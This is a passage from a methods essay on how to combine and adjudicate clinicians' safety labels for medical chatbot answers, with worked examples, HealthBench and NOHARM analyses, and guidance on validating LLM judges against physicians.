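For an average flag rate, a short formula explains why the margin grows with the number of clinicians per answer. With $L$ labels in total and $K$ clinicians per answer, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2_{answers} + \sigma^2_{within}}{L}$$

where $\sigma^2_{answers}$ is how much the probability of a flag varies from one answer to another, and $\sigma^2_{within}$ is how much clinicians vary on the same answer. Both are about 0.044 for the imaginary chatbot. Since $K$ only ever makes the total larger, one clinician per answer is the most precise choice.

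The formula leaves out the work of preparing new answers. If preparing a question, an answer and a rubric takes as much work as $c$ labels, the best number of clinicians per answer is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma^2_{within}/\sigma^2_{answers}}$, which is close to $\sqrt{c}$ here. A team should therefore use two clinicians per answer if each new item takes as much work as four labels, and three if it takes as much as nine.

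The formula also assumes that clinicians are equally strict. In HealthBench, physicians' rates had a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. If the six clinicians' rates varied half as much, the margin would be ±3.1 points with one clinician per answer and ±3.6 with three, so the choice between the designs would matter much less. Recruiting twelve clinicians for 100 labels each would reduce the ±3.1 to ±2.5 with the same total number of labels.

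Research on other kinds of rating appears to conflict on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, in simulations based on seven datasets, that comparisons of two models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each.

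*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) helps to explain the conflict. Pandita, Welty and colleagues resampled ratings from existing datasets to create two artificial models, one that imitated the human raters and one with 30% of its labels altered at random. Then they asked how many labels a statistical test needed to tell the two apart.

Pandita and colleagues used a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. When they reduced each conversation's ratings to the most common label and scored accuracy, the test needed about 5,000 labels. When they compared the full spread of opinion, about 1,000 were enough, with 100 ratings on each of ten conversations. For accuracy on a set of social media comments, one rating per comment worked best. More raters per item therefore help most when a study measures how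 opinion divides, and much less when it estimates a rate.

These results apply only loosely to clinicians because none of the data are medical, and the artificial models imitate raters' labels instead of writing answers for raters to judge. Few teams could pay 100 physicians to read each answer.

They also found that results look more certain when a test ignores who gave each label. Most statistical tests do this, treating every label as separate evidence even though the same few people produce many of them. For accuracy on the 350 conversations, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference if the models were equally good) was 0.045 when the simulation kept track of who had rated what, and 0.019 when it did not. On the social media comments, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500.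 In Jafari and colleagues' study, only three psychiatrists gave the 1,080 scores for each quality, so a test that treats those scores as independent will exaggerate how certain the result is.

### One chatbot, seven unsafe rates

Suppose the team has 1,000 answers from the imaginary chatbot, and 50 are clearly unsafe, 150 are borderline and 800 are sound. The team gives each answer to one, three or five clinicians.

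| Clinicians per answer | Any flag | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Three | 17.2% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| Five | 21.4% | 7.4% | 3.0% |

The any-flag figure for three clinicians, for example, comes from the chance that at least one of them flags each kind of answer:

$$50(1-0.1^3) + 150(1-0.7^3) + 800(1-0.99^3) \approx 172$$

Adding clinicians raises the any-flag rate and lowers the unanimous rate, because each new clinician may be the first to flag an answer or the only one not to. With enough clinicians, 100% of the chatbot's answers would count as unsafe under the any-flag rule and 0% under the unanimous rule. A published rate of either kind is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how many clinicians judged each answer.

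The rules also differ in which answers they count.

| Rule | Clearly unsafe (of 50) | Borderline (of 150) | Sound (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 45 | 45 | 8 |
| Any of three | 50 | 99 | 24 |
| Majority of three | 49 | 32 | 0 |
| All three | 36 | 4 | 0 |

A majority rule removes nearly all the stray flags and keeps nearly all the clear dangers. As the panel grows, the share of answers it labels unsafe approaches 5%, because the clearly unsafe answers are the only ones a clinician is more likely than not to flag. Whether 5% is the correct rate depends on what the borderline answers are. If three in ten clinicians have a good reason to object to them, a large panel's majority vote will hide a real problem.

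On average, 9.8% of all labels are "unsafe", however many clinicians take part. This is the chance that a randomly chosen clinician on the panel flags a randomly chosen answer from the set.

All these figures assume that, among answers of the same kind, one clinician's label doesn't help predict another's. Real labels won't fully meet this assumption. Suppose that each clinician has a 0.5 chance of flagging half the borderline answers and a 0.1 chance of flagging the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the any-flag rate for three clinicians drops from 17.2% to 16.0% and the unanimous rate rises from 4.1% to 4.6%. Shared training or discussion would bring the two rates closer still, and if the clinicians always agreed, every figure would be 9.8%.

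If clinicians differ in strictness but their average flag rate stays the same, more answers get at least one flag and fewer are flagged unanimously. When all three clinicians flag borderline answers with a probability of 0.3, at least one flags 99 of them and all three flag four. When one clinician's probability is 0.6 and the other two's is 0.15, those counts become 107 and two.

A team that only wants majority verdicts can save money by asking two clinicians first and adding a third only when they split. This gives the same verdicts as having three clinicians judge every answer, because the third can't outvote two who agree. In the example, the first two would split on about 88 answers, so the team would need about 2,088 labels instead of 3,000. However, it couldn't measure the any-flag and unanimous rates for three clinicians, and it would have to keep the third from knowing that the first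 two disagreed.

### How reliable an average is

Studies that use scores often report the reliability of the panel's average, which can hide how little the individual clinicians agreed. The Spearman–Brown formula links the two. If $r$ is the reliability of one clinician's score, the average of $k$ clinicians has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) are related in exactly this way, so a reader can turn the formula round and recover one from the other.

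Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, took 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each. Five physicians, mostly trainees, scored all 90 answers from 1 to 5 on logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. They did not know which model had written which answer. The ICC(2,k) for the five was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.59), which implies that the reliability of one physician's scores was

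$$r = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.49}{5 - 4 \times 0.49} \approx 0.16$$

The same conversion turns the confidence interval into 0.11 to 0.22. Afolabi and colleagues describe the clinicians' agreement as moderate, which applies to the average of all five. A single clinician's reliability of 0.16 is poor by Cicchetti's bands. If the formula holds for larger panels, a panel would need 21 similar physicians for its average to reach a reliability of 0.80.

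Ten laypeople scored the same answers for how actionable, understandable and trustworthy they were, and their ICC(2,k) was 0.50. Half as many physicians reached a similar figure. For a single layperson, the figure is about 0.09. The two groups judged different qualities, so their results are only roughly comparable.

The study gives a single ICC for the physicians, so it doesn't show how well they agreed about harm in particular. Their average harm scores were 1.69 for ChatGPT, 2.03 for Claude and 2.04 for Gemini, where lower is safer. One physician's score for one answer is much less trustworthy than these averages. The averages are more useful than the low reliability suggests because every physician scored all three models, so a strict one raised all three averages.

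### What more clinicians cannot fix

The error in a panel's average has two parts:

$$b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is clinician $j$'s own error, from strictness, mood or a slip, and $b$ is an error the whole panel shares. The individual errors tend to cancel as $k$ grows, but $b$ stays the same size. Agreement measures don't reveal $b$, because clinicians who make the same mistake agree with one another.

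Suppose an answer contains a danger that cardiologists recognise but family doctors usually do not, and each family doctor has a 5% chance of flagging it. A majority of three family doctors will flag it 0.7% of the time, and a majority of five only 0.1% of the time. Adding family doctors makes the wrong verdict more likely, and their agreement that the answer is safe will look excellent.

Adding a specialist, such as a cardiologist, to catch dangers that other clinicians miss helps only if the combining rule labels an answer unsafe when the specialist alone flags it. If the cardiologist has a 0.9 probability of flagging a danger that the two family doctors on the panel usually miss, an any-flag rule catches it 91% of the time and a majority rule about 9% of the time.

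### How NOHARM combined its ratings

Wu and colleagues made the rule for combining clinicians' ratings part of the scoring key in their benchmark, NOHARM. They asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each of 100 cases, then merged the resulting 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options. Two specialists and an internist, or three specialists, rated each option without seeing one another's scores. An automated grader then compared each tested model's advice with the rated options.

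The revised version, from 2026, adds ten altered versions of each of the 100 original cases, for a total of 1,100. The physicians gave 12,747 ratings, exactly three per option, so the variants rest on the same judgements as the original cases. A model that fails a case also tends to fail its variants. Wu and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 within cases, which means the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated ones. To allow for this, they resample whole cases with their variants when they calculate confidence intervals.

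The 95.5% "concordance" counts scores as agreeing if they differ by no more than two points, although a single point can separate moderate harm from severe harm. Three physicians who consider an option appropriate will each score it 7, 8 or 9, so their scores always count as concordant, however much they differ about the harm of omitting it.

A stricter figure is more informative. For 84% of the options, all three physicians gave the same score or one differed from the other two by a single point. That would have happened 56% of the time if they had agreed that an option was appropriate and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, so they shared some sense of severity. But scores of 9, 9 and 8 meet this standard even though one physician saw moderate harm where two saw severe harm. Both percentages cover only the options classed as appropriate or inappropriate, not the uncertain ones, where one would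 expect more disagreement.

A harm counted as "severe" only if the physicians were unanimous. A split lowered it by one grade, so ratings of 9, 9 and 8 became moderate. The revised scoring weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24, so one dissenting physician could cut the penalty for an error by two thirds.

A majority rule would count ratings of 9, 9 and 8 as severe, so the published rates of potential severe harm (2.9% to 24.6% of cases) could not fall for any model and would probably rise for most. How much they would rise depends on how many moderate errors had a two-to-one split.

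In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, models made between 12 and 40 severe errors per 100 cases and between 57 and 181 moderate ones. If a tenth of the moderate errors had two votes for severe and were reclassified, the number of severe errors would rise by nearly half. The share of cases with a severe error would rise by less, since some of those cases already had one. The rate for the adviser who recommends nothing could rise too, so the models would not necessarily look worse by comparison.

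Outsiders can't calculate the new headline rate from the released data because they would need each physician's score for each option. Wu and colleagues have released only 30% of the cases, keeping the rest private so that developers can't train models on them. In May 2026, before that release, the project's repository, ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, listed test cases and reference responses but no individual ratings. The June release added grading rubrics for the public cases. Even if those rubrics list all three scores, 30 cases are too few for a useful estimate, since at a rate of 10% only three would involve severe harm. The team could easily publish the rates under all three rules without revealing any private cases.

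Requiring all three physicians to agree gives strong support to the claim that some models give dangerous advice, at least for physicians like those on the panel, because even this strict standard finds potential for severe harm in up to a quarter of cases. It gives weaker support for calling the best model safe, because that model's 2.9% leaves out every error that only two of the three physicians considered severe. The physicians may also share habits that no rule for combining their labels can remove. Where they could, Wu and colleagues assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case, but they acknowledge that the ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres.

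### Matching the rule to the purpose

An any-flag rule makes sense when a team is screening for hazards and will recheck every flagged answer, because missing a danger is then worse than raising a false alarm. Three clinicians using this rule would flag practically all of the imaginary chatbot's 50 clearly unsafe answers, while a single clinician would miss five. The team would also have to review 122 other flagged answers, most of them borderline. The share of answers flagged, 17.2%, measures the team's workload and would be misleading as an unsafe rate.

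Requiring unanimity is defensible when a false accusation would do serious harm, such as when the team plans to tell a developer that a specific answer is dangerous. It can also support a claim that a problem is at least a certain size, but it should not support a claim of safety, because it would miss 14 of the 50 clearly unsafe answers with three clinicians and 20 with five. A majority rule is a reasonable compromise when the clinicians have similar expertise and each answer needs one verdict, as in a reference set for later tests.

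Comparing two models is difficult even when both are tested with the same clinicians, questions and rule for combining labels. One model may give more clearly unsafe answers than the other but fewer borderline ones.

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsafe, borderline, sound | 50, 150, 800 | 70, 60, 870 |
| Share of labels that are "unsafe" | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Any of three | 17.2% | 13.5% |
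| Majority of three | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| All three | 4.1% | 5.3% |

The second chatbot looks safer if one clinician's flag is enough to count an answer as unsafe, while the first looks safer if every clinician must flag it. A majority rule shows no difference between them. Reporting only one rule would hide this, so a team should publish the comparison under several. If the ranking changes, readers can decide whether they care more about clear dangers or about answers that divide clinicians.

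The share of labels that are "unsafe" is the best main figure for estimating a rate, because adding clinicians makes it more precise without pushing it up or down. It mixes clear dangers with borderline answers, so researchers should also report the majority and unanimous rates. They should choose the main figure before labelling starts, because with five clinicians per answer, a team that has already seen the labels could report anything from 3.0% to 21.4% for the same chatbot.

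## Finding out why clinicians split

In the imaginary chatbot's set of 1,000 answers, two clinicians would split on about 88. Of these, 63 would be borderline, 16 would be sound answers that one clinician flagged by mistake, and nine would be clearly dangerous answers that one clinician missed. A rule for combining their labels treats all 88 the same way. Researchers who find out why each pair split can correct the mistakes and keep the real differences of opinion.

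### What HealthBench's physicians judged

The largest set of physician labels on chatbot answers comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025 with 5,000 health conversations. The 60,896 labels come from 186 of the project's 262 physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI health summaries that reuses these labels, counts 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion.

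The physicians judged answers against 34 general criteria, each shared by many conversations. The criteria cover quality as well as safety. Some are about emergencies, and others are about whether the answer asked for missing information or expressed a suitable amount of doubt. A physician who marked a criterion as "not met" did not necessarily think the answer was unsafe, so the labels can't be used to calculate how often physicians considered answers unsafe.

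The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of their labels and split on 22.5% of the cases. They split least over expressing doubt (19.2%) and most over seeking context (30.0%). They split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, the group most closely related to safety. If they also marked those criteria as met in 77% of their labels, kappa for emergency referrals would be only about 0.27.

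Many of the emergency conversations have no single correct referral. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the categories that physicians had given to 482 of them. For 453 of these, a majority of physicians had chosen the same category, labelling 139 as emergencies, 134 as not emergencies and 180 as conditional, meaning that the right advice depended on facts the user had not given.

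HealthBench (Arora and colleagues) reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, which looks too low for a split rate of 22.5%. The figures are probably macro F1 scores, which average how often physicians confirm each other's "met" labels and how often they confirm each other's "not met" labels. The overall rates imply about 85% for "met" and 51% for "not met", and the average of 68% is within the published range. About half of one physician's "not met" labels would therefore have been "met" if a colleague had done the grading.

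### Dividing up the variance

Arora and colleagues listed possible reasons for the disagreement, including unclear criteria, unclear conversations and different tolerance of risk, but did not measure how much each contributed. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to do so with a variance decomposition. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, which gives the labels a total variance of about 0.18, and divided that total among possible sources. If some physicians mark far more criteria as met than others do, physician identity accounts for part of the variance. If some criteria are far harder to meet, the criterion accounts for another part. Their model was

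$$\text{label} = \text{average} + \text{physician} + \text{criterion} + \text{residual}$$

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as noise, but it also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The residual would have been about 84% even if no two physicians had ever disagreed.

The published rates give a more exact version of the earlier estimate of about 60% for noise. The variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, so its share of the total is

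$$\frac{0.225/2}{0.77 \times 0.23} \approx 0.64$$

So about 64% of the variance is disagreement within cases, and 36% comes from differences between cases. The 36% is also the chance-corrected agreement, because two physicians who labelled at random with the same pass rate would agree 64.6% of the time:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

| Source of variance | Published model | Allowing for differences between answers |
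|---|---|---|
| Physician's leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between answers | in the residual | about 21% |
| Other disagreement about the same answer | in the residual | about 61% |
| Residual | 81.8% | none |

Borgohain and Mariathas could check this estimate by adding a term for the case, since every case has at least two labels.

Physicians in Japan agreed about as often as those in HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine, with criteria specific to each conversation. Two physicians independently judged whether a chatbot's answers met the criteria, and agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. Kappa was higher than in HealthBench (0.51 versus 0.36) because the Japanese physicians marked only about half of the criteria as met.

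The 61% includes both random error and views that a physician would repeat if asked again. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate those views from day-to-day inconsistency.

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the little evidence on how consistent doctors are with their own earlier judgments. Three doctors compared outputs from different models, then repeated the comparisons two weeks later without seeing their earlier choices. The intraclass correlations between the two rounds were 0.93, 0.65 and 0.60. If HealthBench's physicians were about as consistent, day-to-day inconsistency would account for between 7 and 40 of the 61 points. This wide range comes from a small study in which the company John Snow Labs compared its own models with GPT-4o on preference rather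 than safety.

### Missing information and genuine uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases split physicians, and found that most explained no more than about 3% of the variation. They conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. But a feature that explains little of the variation can still make a large difference to how often physicians split, because a split is a yes-or-no event that is hard to predict even when its probability is known. For example, the criterion explained only 3.9% of the variation, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. Physicians might therefore split on 15% of cases under one criterion and 30% under another.

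Missing information made a bigger difference. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately classified the user's question by the kind of uncertainty it involved.

| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3.4% of the variation. Yet if the last group had split as rarely as the first, the overall split rate for these cases would have fallen by almost a third, from 19.2% to 13.3%. In a separate classification of 3,230 cases, physicians split on 35.3% of cases where the question gave too little context and 25.8% of cases where it gave enough.

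Filling in the missing facts might not reduce disagreement by the full gap, because the comparison does not hold the criterion constant. Physicians split most over criteria about seeking context. If those criteria came up more often with incomplete questions, they may explain part of the gap.

The result for genuine uncertainty is surprising, since one would expect physicians to disagree where medicine has no clear answer. The physicians may have been judging how the answer handled the uncertainty. Two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer rightly called the evidence mixed. They might agree less easily on whether recommending one of those treatments was unsafe, so the finding may not apply to safety labels.

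### Physicians, specialties and middling answers

Borgohain and Mariathas found seven physicians whose labels were unusually variable, but removing their votes lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so these physicians account for very little of the disagreement.

A language model sorted the questions by medical specialty, and no two specialties differed significantly in how often physicians split. The rates were 20.8% for family medicine, 24.1% for emergency medicine and 25.0% for ophthalmology. These are the specialties of the questions, not of the physicians, so the comparison does not show whether a cardiologist and a family doctor would label the same answer differently.

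Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians disagree less within their own field, and found no effect. The data do not record specialties, so they inferred each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded. They acknowledge that this proxy is too weak to rule out a real effect.

Physicians split most over answers of middling quality, which fits the idea that clear successes and clear failures are easy to judge. Quality here was the share of physicians' labels that were "met". Physicians split on 1.9% of cases when that share was above 94% and on 38.5% when it was below half. The result is partly circular, because physicians can hardly have disagreed about an answer if nearly all its labels are "met". A weaker relationship remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality score.

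Splits between clinicians were hard to predict from the text. A model using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion ranked a split case above an agreed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using a more detailed numerical representation of the text did no better than guessing. A team therefore can't save money by using these models to pick out the answers that need a second clinician.

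In HealthBench, 94% of cases had two physician judges, so nearly every split is one against one. The answer they split on might be one that half of all physicians would fail, or one that only a tenth would fail. More labels would show how common each view is, but researchers have to ask the clinicians why they hold it.

### What to check when two labels differ

Clinicians should write a short reason whenever they flag an answer. When two labels differ, researchers can then go through the possible causes, starting with the easiest to fix.

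| Check, in this order | If this is the cause | Can adjudication settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone misread the answer or overlook part of it? | That clinician corrects the label | Yes, usually quickly |
| Did the clinicians imagine different patients? | State what to assume, then relabel | Yes, once everyone assumes the same |
| Did they read the criterion differently? | Rewrite it, then relabel every answer it affects | Yes, but someone has to choose the rule |
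| Do they disagree about a medical fact? | Consult a guideline or a specialist | Often, if good evidence exists |
| Do they differ over how much risk is acceptable? | Keep both labels | No |

Some splits may be slips. A family doctor who labeled the warfarin reply safe, for example, may not have noticed that the man takes warfarin. To check for slips, the researchers can ask each clinician to reread the answer before seeing the other's label. They should mix in some answers the clinicians agreed on, so that the request doesn't reveal a split.

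Some apparent splits are trivial. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, had pairs of oncologists answer questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. A senior haematologist reviewed the pairs of answers that differed and classed 39.2% as equivalent, 36.4% as clinically insignificant disagreements, and only 8.4% as clinically significant ones. These oncologists wrote their own answers, so they could say the same thing in different words. That is less likely when clinicians choose between "safe" and "unsafe", but those who chose different labels may still give written reasons that show the same concern.

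**Missing context.** Perhaps the cardiologist pictured a frail man of 80 who takes the ibuprofen at once, and the family doctors pictured a healthy man of 50 who phones the pharmacist first. The researchers can tell the raters what to assume, for instance that the man acts on the reply without asking anyone else. They can't add these facts to the question instead, because the chatbot might have answered the fuller question differently.

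If the study is testing how a chatbot handles incomplete questions, the missing facts should not be filled in, so that clinicians can judge how well the answer dealt with the gap. When the missing facts determine whether a case is an emergency, HealthBench accepts an answer that either asks for them or explains what to do in each situation.

Clinicians may split because the criteria are unclear. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that physicians agreed least on plausible answers that only implied what follow-up was needed or when to seek emergency care. The warfarin reply has the same weakness, since it mentions a pharmacist but not the reason to see one. A criterion should state whether an implied warning is enough to meet it.

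Some clinicians follow a definition strictly, while others label by what they would do in practice. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) suggests this as one reason two oncologists disagreed on 16 of 50 cancer treatment cases. One of them matched the benchmark's label every time.

Borgohain and Mariathas found indirect evidence that physicians interpret the same HealthBench criteria differently. When their analysis allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, the share of variance due to the criterion halved. Differences in interpretation may therefore account for about 8 of the 61 points of disagreement, more than three times as much as differences in physicians' general leniency.

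Trying out the criteria on real answers is a better way to find such differences than asking clinicians to approve the wording beforehand, which will not catch them all. In Hisada and colleagues' study, both reviewing physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, but in the same sessions they disagreed on almost a quarter of their verdicts about whether an answer met a criterion.

A middle label can add another unclear boundary. Two physicians in *TAF-MED* (2026) labelled 1,200 chatbot answers as safe, unsafe or in between, and disagreed on 94. In 69 of those disagreements, one physician had chosen the middle label, although only 48 answers had that label after the physicians settled their differences.

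Clinicians may split because they disagree about the facts. If some family doctors think a few days of ibuprofen is harmless with warfarin, researchers can show them the evidence on bleeding. That evidence may not be decisive, and a specialist's opinion is weaker support than a guideline because the specialist could also be wrong. Researchers should therefore record which source settled the dispute.

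Clinicians may agree about the patient, the criterion and the size of the risk, but still label the reply differently because they tolerate different amounts of risk. The differing clinical outlooks that Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists described most likely affect labels in this way. If the clinicians' separate estimates of likelihood and severity match but their labels do not, discussing the facts further is unlikely to help.

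None of these studies sorted disagreements over unsafe labels into all five causes, so nobody knows how common each cause is. A team could find out with little effort by sorting 50 disagreements from a pilot by cause.

### How well adjudication works

The best evidence on adjudication comes from medical images and recordings. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays. Each radiologist first read the images alone. Each panel then discussed its disagreements through anonymous written comments.

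Panelists resolved 88% of the disagreements within two rounds of discussion. But one panel can reach a consensus that another would reject, so Duggan and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the two panels.

| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority of three | Any of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
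| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Compared with a simple majority vote, discussion clearly improved agreement between the two panels on fractures and fluid. It barely improved agreement on most other findings and slightly reduced it on nodules. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, the panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion.

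Whether discussion resolved a disagreement depended on its cause. Radiologists usually disagreed about a fracture because someone had missed it, and they accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. For these findings, counting an image as positive if any radiologist had flagged it worked as well as discussion and took less time. Disagreements about fluid in the lungs were mostly about how much counts as abnormal, and the panels often still disagreed after discussion. Facts could also change radiologists' minds, as when one measured a heart and persuaded two colleagues that it was enlarged.

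The same is probably true of chatbot answers. Overlooking a dangerous dose is like missing a fracture, while disagreeing about whether "check with a pharmacist" is enough of a warning is like disagreeing about a small amount of fluid.

More of the disagreement persisted in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019). Thirty-six sleep specialists, in panels of three, classified 10,349 half-minute segments of sleep recordings. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 segments (44%). They then reviewed these in three rounds, citing the rule behind each decision, but 1,667 (37% of the disagreements) remained unresolved.

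The best predictor of a lasting disagreement was what the specialists disagreed about, such as whether a particular brain wave was present. Disagreements were also more likely, and harder to resolve, when the specialists differed in experience or had filtered the signal differently on their screens. The filtering result is a reason to check that all raters of a language model's answers see the same conversation in the same format.

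Neither study shows how much of the new agreement came from persuasion. Each expert could see the others' labels, and some may have changed theirs to save time or avoid a dispute. Schaekermann and colleagues hid the specialists' identities because dominant people had swayed the discussion in an earlier trial. They also made past arguments open automatically, after some experts in early tests changed their labels without reading the arguments.

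Adjudication can also change the rate. In one of Duggan and colleagues' panels, discussion raised the number of positive images by between 8% and 66% for five of the six findings and lowered it by 6% for fluid. With two clinicians per answer, the imaginary chatbot's unsafe rate after adjudication could be anywhere from 5.4%, if every split ended as "safe", to 14.2%, if every split ended as "unsafe".

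Studies need to decide in advance how to handle unresolved splits. *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers*, a study of questions about hip surgery, assigned the less favourable grade when its eight raters had no clear most common grade and could not agree after discussion. This rule is cautious but raises the unsafe rate. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) instead averaged the two clinicians' severity scores. Averaging suits a severity scale better than a yes-or-no label, where it would only restate the split.

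In that study, the researchers reviewed only scores more than one point apart. They handled simple clarifications themselves and sent the rest to the two clinicians to discuss. When a discussion revealed a situation that the rubric did not cover, the researchers updated it.

A team that reviews only the answers its two clinicians disagree on will miss the mistakes that both made. If each clinician independently spots 80% of the dangerous answers, both will miss 4% of them. Rereading a small sample of the answers that neither flagged gives some idea of how many dangerous ones they missed.

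### Keeping the split on record

Some uses need one label per answer, such as building a reference set to test an automated grader. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full set of labels even then. With only a final label, nobody can tell whether a model made a mistake or agreed with a minority of physicians.

The argument for preserving disagreement is strongest when clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate, because a reader may agree with the clinician who was outvoted. It is weak for slips such as a misread dose, which don't reflect a difference of opinion. If researchers record the cause of each split, they can correct the slips and keep the differences of opinion.

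Dropping the unresolved cases is worse than either choice, because the unsafe rate then covers only the answers that were easiest to judge. Moll and colleagues excluded 6.2% of their questions because they had no agreed answer, and You and colleagues left out the 29 emergency conversations in which no category had a majority. Both teams needed a reference answer and reported the exclusions.

The discussions are also worth keeping. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye care professionals received feedback on their mistakes. Those who also read the experts' discussions of those cases better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis. New raters on a chatbot study could train by reading discussions of answers on which earlier raters disagreed.

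For the warfarin reply, the record would list the cardiologist's "unsafe" label and the two family doctors' "safe" labels, with the reason for each. It would also show that all three had seen the word "warfarin", assumed that the man would act on the reply alone, and accepted the same evidence on bleeding. If they still disagreed, the record would give the cause as "tolerance of risk". The majority label would be "safe", with the cardiologist's objection beside it.

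## Replacing clinicians with a language model judge

Researchers increasingly use language models to label answers because clinicians are slow and expensive. The model, called an LLM judge, receives the question, the answer and the rubric, and returns a label. Wu and colleagues evaluated 49 AI systems on 1,100 benchmark cases. Grading the answers by hand would have required a panel of physicians to read about 50,000 of them. If an LLM judge labels the warfarin reply, its label will contradict either the cardiologist or the two family doctors.

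To validate a judge, researchers run it on answers that clinicians have already labelled. They usually accept the judge if it agrees with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agree with one another. This test can mislead because researchers often calculate the two agreement figures differently. The test also gets easier to pass as clinicians disagree more.

### Agreement with one clinician or with a group

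Suppose that clinicians each label 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently, while a judge labels 85% correctly. Two clinicians agree on 82% of answers, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The majority of nine clinicians is almost always right, so the judge agrees with it on about 85%. Comparing 85% with 82% makes the judge look more accurate than a clinician, although it makes 50% more mistakes.

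A leave-one-out comparison gives the clinicians the same advantage. Researchers set aside one clinician's labels and measure how often they match the majority label of the others. They repeat this for every clinician and average the results.

| Compared with | Judge | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| One other clinician | 78% | 82% |
| The majority of nine other clinicians | 85% | 90% |

Either row is a fair comparison. The mistake is to take the judge's figure from the bottom row and the clinician's from the top.

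The choice made a real difference in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Five language models filled in the missing term in 3,800 German exam-style questions. Ten physicians, working alone and without a practice round, marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked the answers to the same 200 questions.

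On those 200 questions, the mean kappa was 0.61 between two physicians and 0.71 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 with the majority of all ten, well above the first figure but just below the second. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.62, so it would also match a physician's level of agreement by the first figure, but it is clearly below the second.

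The result for Gemini 3 Flash is good evidence that a model can mark short factual answers about as well as a physician. It is weaker evidence about safety labels, because the physicians and the judges had a reference answer, and a one-term answer is unlikely to be dangerous because of what it omits, as the warfarin reply is.

### Judges that hardly ever abstain

The physicians in the German study could abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median physician abstained in 2.7% of ratings on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. The nine language model judges had the same option, but seven of them abstained in at most 0.51% of ratings. These seven included the two that agreed most with the physicians, which never abstained.

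When a physician abstains, researchers know that someone else should review the answer. A judge that never abstains gives every answer a definite label, so researchers can't tell which labels to check. Philipp and colleagues do not conclude that more abstention would solve this, because a judge might abstain on the wrong answers. The two small models that abstained most, in 4% to 6% of ratings, did so nearly as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

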